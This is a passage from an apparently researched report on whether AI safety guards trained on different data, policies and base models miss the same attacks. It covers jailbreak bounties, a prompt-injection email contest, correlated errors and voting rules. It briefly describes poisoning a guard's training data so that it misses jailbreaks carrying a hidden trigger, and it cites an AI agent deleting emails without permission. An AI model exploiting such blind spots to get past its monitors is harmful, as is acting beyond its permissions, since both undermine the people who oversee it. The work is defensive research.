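| Text classifier and newer probe | 39.6%, 11.9% | 7.6% | 4.7% | 0.18 |
| Older probe and newer probe | 23.9%, 11.9% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 0.32 |

The two probes share their training data and have the most correlated errors, as one would expect if shared data causes shared mistakes. But the probes also work in the same way, and the text classifier differs from them in data, design and base model, so the table can't show which of these differences matters.

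Despite their higher phi, the two probes together miss the fewest attacks, because the text classifier is so much weaker.

The first row needs particular caution because contestants often aimed at one guard at a time. An attack tuned to get past the text classifier might still be easy for a probe to catch, which lowers phi. Nobody had aimed these attacks at the newer probe, which joined only in the second phase, so the second and third rows are easier to compare. The attacks came from only 292 teams, many of which reused their own ideas, so the figures are less precise than they would be with 25,323 independent attacks.

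The guards' false alarms also overlapped. On 1,000 ordinary business emails, the text classifier, the two probes and the language-model judge wrongly flagged 0%, 4.0%, 5.7% and 5.0%, respectively. If their errors had been independent, about 14% of the emails would have set off at least one guard, but only 10% did.

On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's first bounty, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against the input guard alone and 0.5% once the output guard was added. The output guard stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input guard, although both guards were trained from the same constitution. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output guard alone, so the correlation between the two guards' misses (phi) can't be calculated.

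Cunningham and colleagues compared how different guards rank red-team exchanges by how suspicious they seem. Two fine-tuned guards ranked the exchanges more similarly than a probe and a fine-tuned guard did, even though all of them had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned guard also stopped more attacks than combining the two fine-tuned guards. So a different kind of guard can make somewhat different mistakes without a different data source. However, the correlation between guards' scores doesn't measure how often two guards miss the same attack.

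All of these comparisons use live attacks as test data. None compares a guard trained on live attacks with one trained on other data, so the effect of live-attack training data on co-failure remains unmeasured. The email contest's data would suit such a test because each submission has a team number. A developer could train one guard on some teams' attacks and another on synthetic attacks, then count how many of the remaining teams' attacks both guards miss.

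### What live data cost

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. That is close to what Vidgen and colleagues paid their writers, although the bounty's rewards depended on success. These figures exclude staff time and the cost of running the programme. Later bounties offered up to $35,000 for a single attack.

Someone also has to sort real attacks from everything else. A language model labelled about 138,000 first-phase prompts from the email contest and classed roughly a quarter as unclear or not an attack. When Abdelnabi's team checked 200 of the released labels by hand, 198 were right. Checking labels by hand is much harder for a deployment log, where nearly everything is harmless.

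Logs raise the most serious privacy problem because users may have typed private things they never agreed to share. Contestants had accepted rules that allowed Microsoft to publish their entries, and Anthropic added explicit terms on data storage and use to its later bounties. Privacy is probably one reason public research covers contests much more than logs.

Live collection can also be slow. The email contest's two phases ran from December 2024 to April 2025, with more than a month between them. Retraining on deployment logs can't start until someone has noticed an attack.

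Finally, attackers can deliberately contribute bad data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that corrupting 1% of the training data in Rapid Response, a method Anthropic uses in production, could make a guard miss up to 96% of jailbreaks containing a hidden trigger. If a company retrains two guards on the same stream of observed attacks, an attacker could give both the same blind spot.

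## Do independently drafted policies reduce shared errors?

A guard's training text can come from human writers, generator models and live attackers, but someone has to decide which of it is harmful. If two developers use the same policy to decide, their guards can share a blind spot even when the text comes from completely different sources. Having separate teams draft the policies is meant to prevent this.

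### How a policy shapes the data

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case, in which the Qwen team divided its policy into detailed topics, collected starter prompts for each one, and had language models write more. Several of the team's own Qwen models then voted on the labels, following instructions the team had written. The policy therefore affected which examples existed, which labels they got and how the models resolved borderline cases.

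If the policy omits a harm, that harm gets no starter prompts, and labellers who follow the policy will mark any example of it as safe, even one from a red-teamer or live attacker.

Separate policies can also have the same gap. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Air Canada became legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered customers. Mistaken refund offers are far outside the harm categories of guards like Llama Guard, so a second guard with another conventional safety policy wouldn't have helped.

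Qwen's own tests suggest that guards can share a large gap. Its policy covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events and public figures. On 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, its largest guard got an F1 of 88.6 out of 100 in its stricter setting. Six of the seven rival guards, which came from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, scored between 5.7 and 19.8. A calculation from those scores shows that each of the six caught only about 3–12% of the harmful prompts, so any two of them must have missed at least three quarters of the harmful prompts in common.

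Language explains part of this. All six guards lost between 4 and 21 points when the Qwen team translated a different English test into Chinese. A guard whose policy permits such political statements was also right to pass them. But NVIDIA's guard did worst, and its policy lists political misinformation, so naming a harm in a policy doesn't ensure that the guard will catch it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

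A software specification plays much the same role as a policy because it defines what every version of a program must do, so the 27-version experiment that Littlewood and colleagues discuss is a useful comparison. For that experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia write nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine write eighteen. All the students worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

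Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. By chance, the two would probably have had no failures in common.

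Many of the common faults were natural mistakes for people working alone. For instance, more than one student checked only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line.

The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the multi-version method, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs were too small, the development process was too casual, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs included only one identical pair.

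In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the six-program study had never tested independence, and that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They added that the study's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their strongest point was that a team led by NASA, including one of the critics, had tested 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion. They also stressed that they had shown only that independence failed for one problem, and had not shown that writing several versions was useless.

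The experiment suggests that separate policies won't remove every shared error. Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the common faults to the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. If they were right, students with separate specifications for the same system would probably have made many of the same mistakes. Some inputs will likewise be hard for a guard to classify under any reasonable policy.

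However, the experiment can't show how much separate specifications would help, because every program had the same one. It also couldn't have detected an omission in the specification. If the specification had left out a kind of threat, the reference program would have ignored it too, and the tests wouldn't have counted the omission as a failure. A test set labelled under a guard's own policy can't reveal omissions in that policy either.

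Other researchers had used more than one specification. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy's team checked two independent specifications against each other before anyone wrote a program, which exposed mistakes in the specifications. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different languages, but the same person wrote all three, and nobody tested whether the resulting programs failed independently.

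The question matters again for software because language models have made extra versions easier to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same specification. But this doesn't make the versions more likely to fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical software requires. Guards, however, fail often enough for testers to count their shared misses.

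### Disagreement is not the same as error

Suppose two guards built under different policies disagree on 90 of 1,000 prompts, and the policies prescribe different labels for 70 of those 90. Both guards may be following their own policies correctly on those 70, in which case the disagreement is about definitions. The policies prescribe the same label for each of the other 20, so exactly one guard has erred on each.

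| | Policies prescribe the same label | Policies prescribe different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guards disagree (90 prompts) | 20 prompts: exactly one guard is wrong | 70 prompts: each guard is right under its own policy, or each is wrong |
| Guards agree (910 prompts) | Both are right, or both are wrong | Exactly one guard is wrong under its own policy |

Counting disagreements can't reveal shared errors, because the guards agree whenever they make the same mistake. If neither policy covers the request about the elderly neighbour, both guards will pass it and be counted as right.

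Differences in definition can also lower phi without improving protection. Suppose a company scores both guards under guard A's policy, and guard B's policy permits 50 prompts that A's forbids. If A catches all 50 and B allows them, phi will be lower than if B had caught them too. But the joint miss rate is the same either way, so the lower phi doesn't mean B catches anything A misses.

A guard's score can depend heavily on the definition of "unsafe". Qwen3Guard labels some prompts "controversial", and a company can treat these as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter guard has a published F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis test and 68.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot. In loose mode, its F1 falls to 76.0 on Aegis and rises to 82.8 on ToxicChat. The model is the same in both modes, so these shifts of 14 or 15 points come entirely from how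 the company treats controversial prompts.

The choice of policy can reverse a ranking. In the same tests, WildGuard beats Llama Guard 3 by 18 points on Aegis but trails it by 7 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has a more permissive policy. These results are all for individual guards, so they don't measure how often guards fail together.

Disagreements can also arise under a single policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes in its examples from BeaverTails:

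- An operational failure is a mistake in doing the task, such as judging the user's prompt when the task was to judge the reply.
- Policy ambiguity means that the instructions don't settle the case, for example when a reply declines to answer but explains how to search for the answer.
- Value pluralism means that people have different views about what is acceptable, for example in factual replies about sexual behaviour.

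Among guards' disagreements, only the operational failures are clearly errors. More training examples won't clarify an ambiguous policy, so a developer should identify the cause of each disagreement before trying to fix it.

### Guards that read the policy at run time

Some guards take the policy as part of their input, so a company can change it without retraining. The company could use two independently drafted policies by running the same guard twice, once with each, but this works only if the guard follows the policy it is given, even where that policy differs from the one used in training.

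Llama Guard doesn't reliably follow the policy it is given. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a comparison of moderation methods, tested it with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The guard often passed targeted insults and profanity that the policy explicitly covers, while Llama 4, a general model from the same family, followed the policy correctly. Two copies of Llama Guard with different policies could therefore still miss many of the same things.

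Training can make a guard better at following new policies. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard partly on DynaBench, their dataset of conversations paired with 40,000 policies. They tested it on 543 handcrafted examples whose rules did not appear in the training data. Some of the test policies forbid language that standard harm categories allow, and others permit content that a guard might normally flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's guard got F1 scores between 13 and 24, compared with 73.1 for the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard. DynaGuard's general-purpose base model already scored 60.7, so much of the ability was there before guard training.

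The team also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on different data with the same procedure:

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Four conventional safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Equal mix of the two | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Guards trained under different policies become good at different things. This gives some reason to hope that they also make different mistakes, but the table gives average accuracy, not how often the guards fail on the same messages. The guard trained on DynaBench may catch some harmful messages that the conventional guard misses, or it may miss the same ones and others too. Hoover and colleagues already have both guards, so they could find out by counting the shared misses on WildGuard's test. But the text and labelling differ along with the policies, so the count wouldn't isolate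 the effect of the policies.

DynaBench's 40,000 policies are also much less independent than one would expect from their number. The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and then combined and paraphrased those rules to make the policies. Most of the published examples are business rules, such as a ban on discounts. GPT-4o labelled the conversations under every policy, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect the labels for all the policies.

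A guard can work well on a category added at run time, provided someone has noticed that the category is missing. NVIDIA tested the guard from *Aegis2.0* on four categories that it describes as absent from the training policy: financial, legal and medical advice, and sexual or otherwise inappropriate prompts for image generators. F1 ranged from 0.699 to 0.895. After NVIDIA added training data about keeping a chatbot on topic, F1 improved in every category, to between 0.748 and 0.941. But the three advice categories weren't entirely new, because the training policy already included "unauthorized advice". The tests also used synthetic prompts written for the new categories, so they can't show whether the guard would catch a harm that nobody had named.

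OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason through a supplied policy before giving a verdict. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the larger model labeled 46.3% of inputs correctly under every supplied policy. That standard is demanding, since a model that was right 92.6% of the time under each of ten policies would get the same score if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or whether the errors under different policies coincided, so the result can't show whether a second policy would catch what the model missed under the first.

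No published study seems to have trained guards on separately written policies and measured how often they fail on the same inputs. It is therefore still unknown whether independent drafting reduces shared errors, although there is good evidence that policies affect accuracy.

### How independent are the drafters?

Teams working separately may still write similar policies because they read the same laws, industry lists and earlier taxonomies. For *Aegis2.0*, NVIDIA began with categories that overlapped with those of OpenAI, Google's Perspective service, Llama Guard and MLCommons, an industry consortium. The overlap was meant to simplify evaluation and keep categories consistent, which is reasonable for a shared benchmark. But a harm missing from all four sources would also have been missing from this starting list.

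Checking a policy against its own sources won't reveal such a gap. Ant Group's team drew the categories in *SingGuard-NSFA* from three guides by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, and then checked the policy against the same guides. The policy covers 8 of 10 items in one guide, 8 of 17 in another and 6 of 10 in the third. The team says the remaining items fall outside what a guard can judge from a single message. This check can find OWASP items that the policy lacks, but not harms that OWASP left out. The team's external test has a similar limit because it kept only examples that matched the policy's categories.

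Published taxonomies overlap heavily. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses 13 category definitions from Aegis, 14 from BeaverTails and 19 from the related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Mo and colleagues combined the categories of nine datasets into only 15, partly by merging categories that often occurred together. But they found that carrying the old labels over directly caused mismatches and noise, so categories with similar names can still have different boundaries. This combination is unhelpful because similar lists tend to have the same gaps, while different boundaries produce disagreements that aren't errors.

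Two policies that Artificial Analysis printed with its benchmark illustrate both problems. NVIDIA's policy has a general "Sexual" category, while Artificial Analysis's own policy expressly permits a romance scene between consenting adults. Two guards, each correctly following a different one of these policies, could disagree about such a scene. But neither policy has an obvious category for Mo and colleagues' example of an AI agent that deletes emails without permission, so both guards could easily allow it.

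If two teams draft their policies independently, comparing the harms they list gives a rough estimate of how many both left out. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team lists 40 harms and the other lists 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team found three quarters of the first team's harms. If its 50 are also three quarters of all harms, there are about 67 in total. The combined lists contain 60, so about 7 are missing from both.

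Now suppose both teams started from the same published taxonomy, and 38 harms appear on both lists. The same calculation gives a total of about 53, and the combined lists contain 52, so they look nearly complete. The teams may have missed just as many harms as before, but copying from a common source has made the estimate far too low. Even independent teams will tend to underestimate the total, because some harms are hard for anyone to think of.

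Giving the teams different starting points would probably help more than keeping them apart. One team could work from the law and another from cases that fraud investigators, doctors or helpline staff have handled, with neither reading an existing taxonomy first. Someone who has helped fraud victims might well list the neighbour's case.

Guards miss much of what some organisations forbid. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on data based on official policies, including those of social media platforms. On the social media data, average recall was 0.479 and average precision was 0.701. Performance also varied widely between categories, which *Poly-Guard* interprets as evidence that developers neglect some risks. These averages combine ordinary errors with differences between the guards' definitions and the platforms', and they don't show whether the guards missed the same examples.

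### What a second policy costs

The most obvious drawback of a second policy is the expert time needed to draft it. *SingGuard-NSFA* has 185 definitions. If an expert takes two hours to write and review each one, which is a guess, a second policy of that size would take 370 hours. The drafters then need to test whether labellers can apply it. Hoover's team went through four rounds of filtering out ambiguous policies and revising the labelling instructions before people agreed with at least 90% of the labels in a sample.

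The developer also has to relabel any existing data under the new policy. Even if language models do most of the relabeling, the 12,327 disputed examples that Mo and colleagues' annotators settled would take people about 205 hours at one minute per example.

A guard that reads policies at run time avoids relabelling, but OpenAI warns that its models can be slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI's own similar system uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to check. This saves money, but content that the smaller classifiers wrongly pass never reaches the model that reads the policy, however good the policy is.

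False alarms are also likely to increase. If either guard can block a prompt, the system in the earlier example blocks all 90 prompts on which the two guards disagree, including 70 that one of the policies permits. Users effectively face the stricter policy wherever the two differ. For example, a guard whose policy was written for a children's app could block anatomical terms that a medical company permits.

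To avoid this, the company has to decide which policy prevails. It could let its main policy settle every case it covers, and use the other guard's flags only for the rest. People would need to review those flags, at least initially, because "safe" under the main policy can mean either that the drafters chose to permit something or that they never considered it. Reviewers can tell these apart much more easily if the main policy lists what it permits as well as what it forbids. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees a flag on the neighbour request can't tell whether it reveals a gap in the main policy or marks something the company meant to allow.

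## What do guards still share when their training data differ?

Two guards can learn from different writers, generators and policies and still start from the same base model. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, SingGuard-NSFA and DynaGuard are all based on Qwen models. As *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes, NVIDIA built its Aegis 2.0 guard on Llama 3, from the same family as Meta's Llama Guard 3. Two guards can also learn from labels by the same language model. Even guards with different base models and labelers may share mistakes, because capable models from different companies often get the same things wrong.

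### Unrelated models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on three tasks. Two of the tasks used multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). On average, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%.

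Part of the overlap comes from shared origins. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither would still agree about 40% of the time when both were wrong, three times the random rate. Using a different base model would therefore reduce the overlap, but much of it would remain.

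More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement on errors is about 5 percentage points higher on the Hugging Face questions and 13 or 14 points higher on HELM.

In the third task, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Two models' deviations from the team's ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because any oddity in the team's ratings would count as an error by every model.

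The multiple-choice results don't show how often two guards fail together. A guard has only two verdicts, so two guards that both misjudge an input always give the same wrong answer. We need to know how often both are wrong, but Kim's main measure includes only cases where both models are. The same limitation applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

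### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that carries over better. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, add up the products for each question, and average over the questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

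chance agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) × w

Here a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and w is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong answers.

CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance because two accurate models often agree just by both being right. Suppose two guards are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of inputs (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and the maximum is 1.

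For guards that give only a verdict, CAPA equals phi when both guards have the same error rate, and is closer to zero than phi when the rates differ. In the example above, phi is therefore also 0.5.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the team found signs that even a very different architecture may not prevent it.

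### Do they share mistakes about safety?

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models which of two replies is better, a task closer to giving safety verdicts than answering exam questions is. The reply pairs come from several datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety, and RewardBench, a general benchmark. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

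| Models compared | RewardBench (400 pairs) | PKU-SafeRLHF (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Most guards are close in size to the small open models, so the top row is probably the better guide to them. The bottom row is more relevant to labelling, because developers often use the strongest model they can afford for that.

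On RewardBench, the errors of a frontier model and a small one had a correlation (phi) of only 0.07. The small models make far more errors, which caps phi at about 0.5, but 0.07 is well below that cap, so the two kinds of model seem to fail on different response pairs.

Wrong labels could explain some of the high correlations. The three frontier models were right on 92% of the RewardBench pairs. If their real error rate were 5%, their errors were independent, and 3% of the labels were wrong, their measured accuracy would be about 92% and phi would be about 0.33. Hossain's team tested for this by flipping labels at random and found little effect, but they used the small models, which make so many real errors that the effect of wrong labels would be hidden. On the safety pairs, the frontier models were right only 71% of the time, so some of their measured errors may be reasonable disagreements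 with the labels.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used more reliable labels. It tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 natural language inference questions, each answered by 100 people. The models' errors had an average phi of 0.39, which dropped to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions that divided people to a similar degree. Questions that are hard for people therefore explain little of the overlap, though some questions may confuse models without confusing people.

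Unstated labelling conventions may also cause shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of automated grader make mistakes in the same places. The data can't show whether this comes from similar training or from rules that the human raters followed but never wrote down.

None of these models had the extensive safety training that a guard gets. Based on these studies, guards are likely to share errors, but we can't use 0.29 or 0.60 as an estimate of phi for two guards.

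### How one model's labels reach several guards

GPT-4 assigned labels for WildGuardMix, extracted jailbreak tactics from logs, and wrote both harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and replies that would be hard for an earlier classifier to label. Human auditors agreed with only 82% of its labels on harmful replies, a lower rate than for prompts. WildGuard, *GLiGuard* and HiveTraceGuard-Pro were all trained on this dataset, so any systematic mistake GPT-4 made could affect all three.

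GPT-4 was also used to check the test set's labels. Three people labelled each item, and Rao and colleagues rechecked the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators. This is a good way to catch human mistakes, but nobody rechecked the mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators shared. *Protect* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose corrections to public labels and audited a sample of the proposed changes. If Gemini agreed with a wrong label, it proposed no change, so the audit could not catch the error.

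A guard doesn't necessarily copy every mistake in its labels. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models became more accurate than the ones that labelled their data.

Goel's team then looked at test questions that the larger model got right after training on correct labels but the labelling model got wrong. After training on the labelling model's answers instead, the larger model got 71.9% of these questions right, so it picked up about 28% of the labelling model's errors on them. The training method gave extra weight to the larger model's own confident answers, so ordinary fine-tuning might copy more errors.

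A labelling mistake becomes a shared miss only if both guards copy it, so the rate at which guards copy mistakes strongly affects how many misses they share. Suppose a labelling model wrongly passes 5% of harmful cases, and each guard independently misses 5% of the rest. If each guard copies 80% of the labelling mistakes, both miss 3.4% of harmful cases. If each copies only 28%, both miss 0.6%.

Using a different labelling model for the second guard helps less if the two labelling models make similar mistakes. At the 80% copying rate, it lowers the joint miss rate from 3.4% to 0.8% if their mistakes are independent, but only to 2.4% if their mistakes correlate at 0.60, as the frontier models' errors did on the safety pairs.

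Labels that all lean the same way can also change how a guard classifies other examples. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe when training a guard that checks model replies, but didn't add similar unsafe ones. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. A labelling model that is consistently too lenient about a topic could have the same effect on every guard trained on its labels.

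Goel's experiment also suggests choosing a labelling model that is unlike the base model. The less similar the two were, the more the larger model gained from training (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). SingGuard-NSFA instead used Qwen models to label the data for guards that also started from Qwen.

### When the generator and the judge are related

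A related problem arises if one model writes training data and a similar model checks the results. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how much a judge favours a student trained on that judge's own answers. If that judge prefers the student in 60% of comparisons and another judge does so in 40%, the average is 50%. The score is then 20%, because 60 is a fifth more than 50. The final score averages this over the two students in a pair. The table shows how the final score varied with the relationship between generator and judge, in tests using GPT-4o, Gemini and students based on Mistral-7B.

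| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 pair. The score compares two judges, so this could mean that neither was biased or that both had the same bias.

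Leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Rewriting the students' answers to remove differences in style cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when the generators chose the better of two answers instead of writing the training answers. Choosing between answers is closer to labelling data for a guard, though the training method differed too.

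These are preferences between chatbot replies, and nobody has measured the same effect for safety verdicts. The most likely danger for guards is in testing. If one model labels both the training and test data, or two models from the same series do, a guard's score may be too high. Labels from people or from a different model family would reduce that risk.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

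Training data can also carry a model's habits in a form that people can't see. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They filter out everything except the numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, without the instruction about cats.
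4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

Cloud's team found that this mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Later studies find some transfer between different models, but it is usually much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in only a few percent.

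*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether preferences pass from teacher to student in many small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, which have different architectures, 14% did. The typical effect among those students was also smaller, at 2.5 percentage points compared with 35.3.

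Even with a shared base model, the effect can disappear:

- **Different instructions.** Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student to prefer wolves. It mentioned them in 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 13% when the test had none. The untrained model's rate was 9%.
- **More than one teacher.** Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, report that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect, and so does paraphrasing the prompts.
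- **Some training methods.** Nief's team found no effect when they updated all of the model's parameters instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did find one with full training, in a much smaller model, so this condition is in dispute.
- **Some models.** *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) finds essentially no transfer in Ministral.

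Ordinary prose may pass traits between models more effectively than numbers do. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's paraphrases increased a student's preference for dolphins by 18 or 19 points, even when the text contradicted that preference. The teacher and student were the same model, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other work in which ordinary text passed traits between model families.

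Guards are probably less exposed than these students, who learned to reproduce the teacher's text. A guard usually reads that text and learns to produce only a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes this standard setup, in which errors in predicting the prompt don't affect training. Guards that also learn to write another model's explanations, as in *Safety Through Reasoning*, reproduce much more of that model's text and may be at greater risk.

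*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports the closest result to a bias in a guard's verdicts. In seven of eight models, students picked up their teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions, with shifts ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. A similar bias towards answering "safe" could matter for a guard, but nobody seems to have tested for one.

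A developer can easily reduce the risk by choosing a generator from a different model family than the guard's base model. Schrodi's result is also a reason to use several generators, apart from any extra coverage they provide.

### What different data can still change

None of the four ways of varying the data changes the base model. How they affect the other common causes depends on who assigns the labels.

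| Change | Labelling model | Mistakes common to capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks | Unchanged unless people also label them | Can remain in the labels |
| Several generators | Unchanged | Can remain in the text and labels |
| Live attacks | Unchanged unless people or observed outcomes supply the labels | Can remain in the labels |
| A second policy | Often the same model with new instructions | Can remain in the labels |

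However, fine-tuning can change a guard's verdicts a great deal even when the base model stays the same. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a 17-point drop in recall from relabelling alone. Ant Group's team greatly raised Llama Guard 3's recall on the team's own benchmark just by training new classifiers on the model's existing activations. Those activations already contained the information needed for the right verdicts, and the new training data taught the classifiers to use it.

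Models with the same base don't make identical mistakes either. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Sharing a base model and training data therefore raised the correlation, but it remained well below 1.

In another test, Hossain's team trained three different base models on the same data, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The shared data therefore didn't make these models' errors more alike. But the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, and whether the correlation rose or fell depended on which base models were compared. Guards trained on hundreds of thousands of examples could behave differently.

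Whether new data can fix a shared miss probably depends on what the base model can already recognise. If it can recognise that the messages to the elderly neighbour build up to a theft, a modest number of correctly labelled examples may change the guard's verdict. If it is too small to follow how the favours escalate over a week, a guard built on it will probably still miss the request, and the company would do better to build its second guard on a more capable model.

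## Should diverse data train one guard or several?

A developer with data from several sources can pool it to train a single guard, or train a separate guard on each source and combine their verdicts. A pooled guard can learn from all the sources, and only one model has to run on each message. But the developer usually has to relabel the sources to a single standard first, which removes their differences in judgment. Separate guards can each keep their own policy, and the developer can retrain one without changing the rest. However, each guard learns from less data, and they all have to be run.

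### What the voting rule does

With separate guards, the company can block a message if any guard flags it, or only if most do. The table compares the two rules for three guards that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks, independent errors | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Two of three flags block, independent errors | 2.8% | 0.03% |
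| Either rule, identical errors | 10% | 1% |

A majority vote keeps false alarms low, but it can discard a correct warning that only one guard's training data made possible. If only the guard trained on fraud investigators' cases flags the request about the elderly neighbour, the other two outvote it.

The any-flag rule avoids this, but false alarms limit how many guards a company can add. Six guards, each with a 1% false-positive rate, will together flag about 5.9% of harmless messages if their errors are independent, and up to 6% if no two wrongly flag the same message. On a million harmless messages a day, they would wrongly block up to 60,000, compared with 10,000 for one guard.

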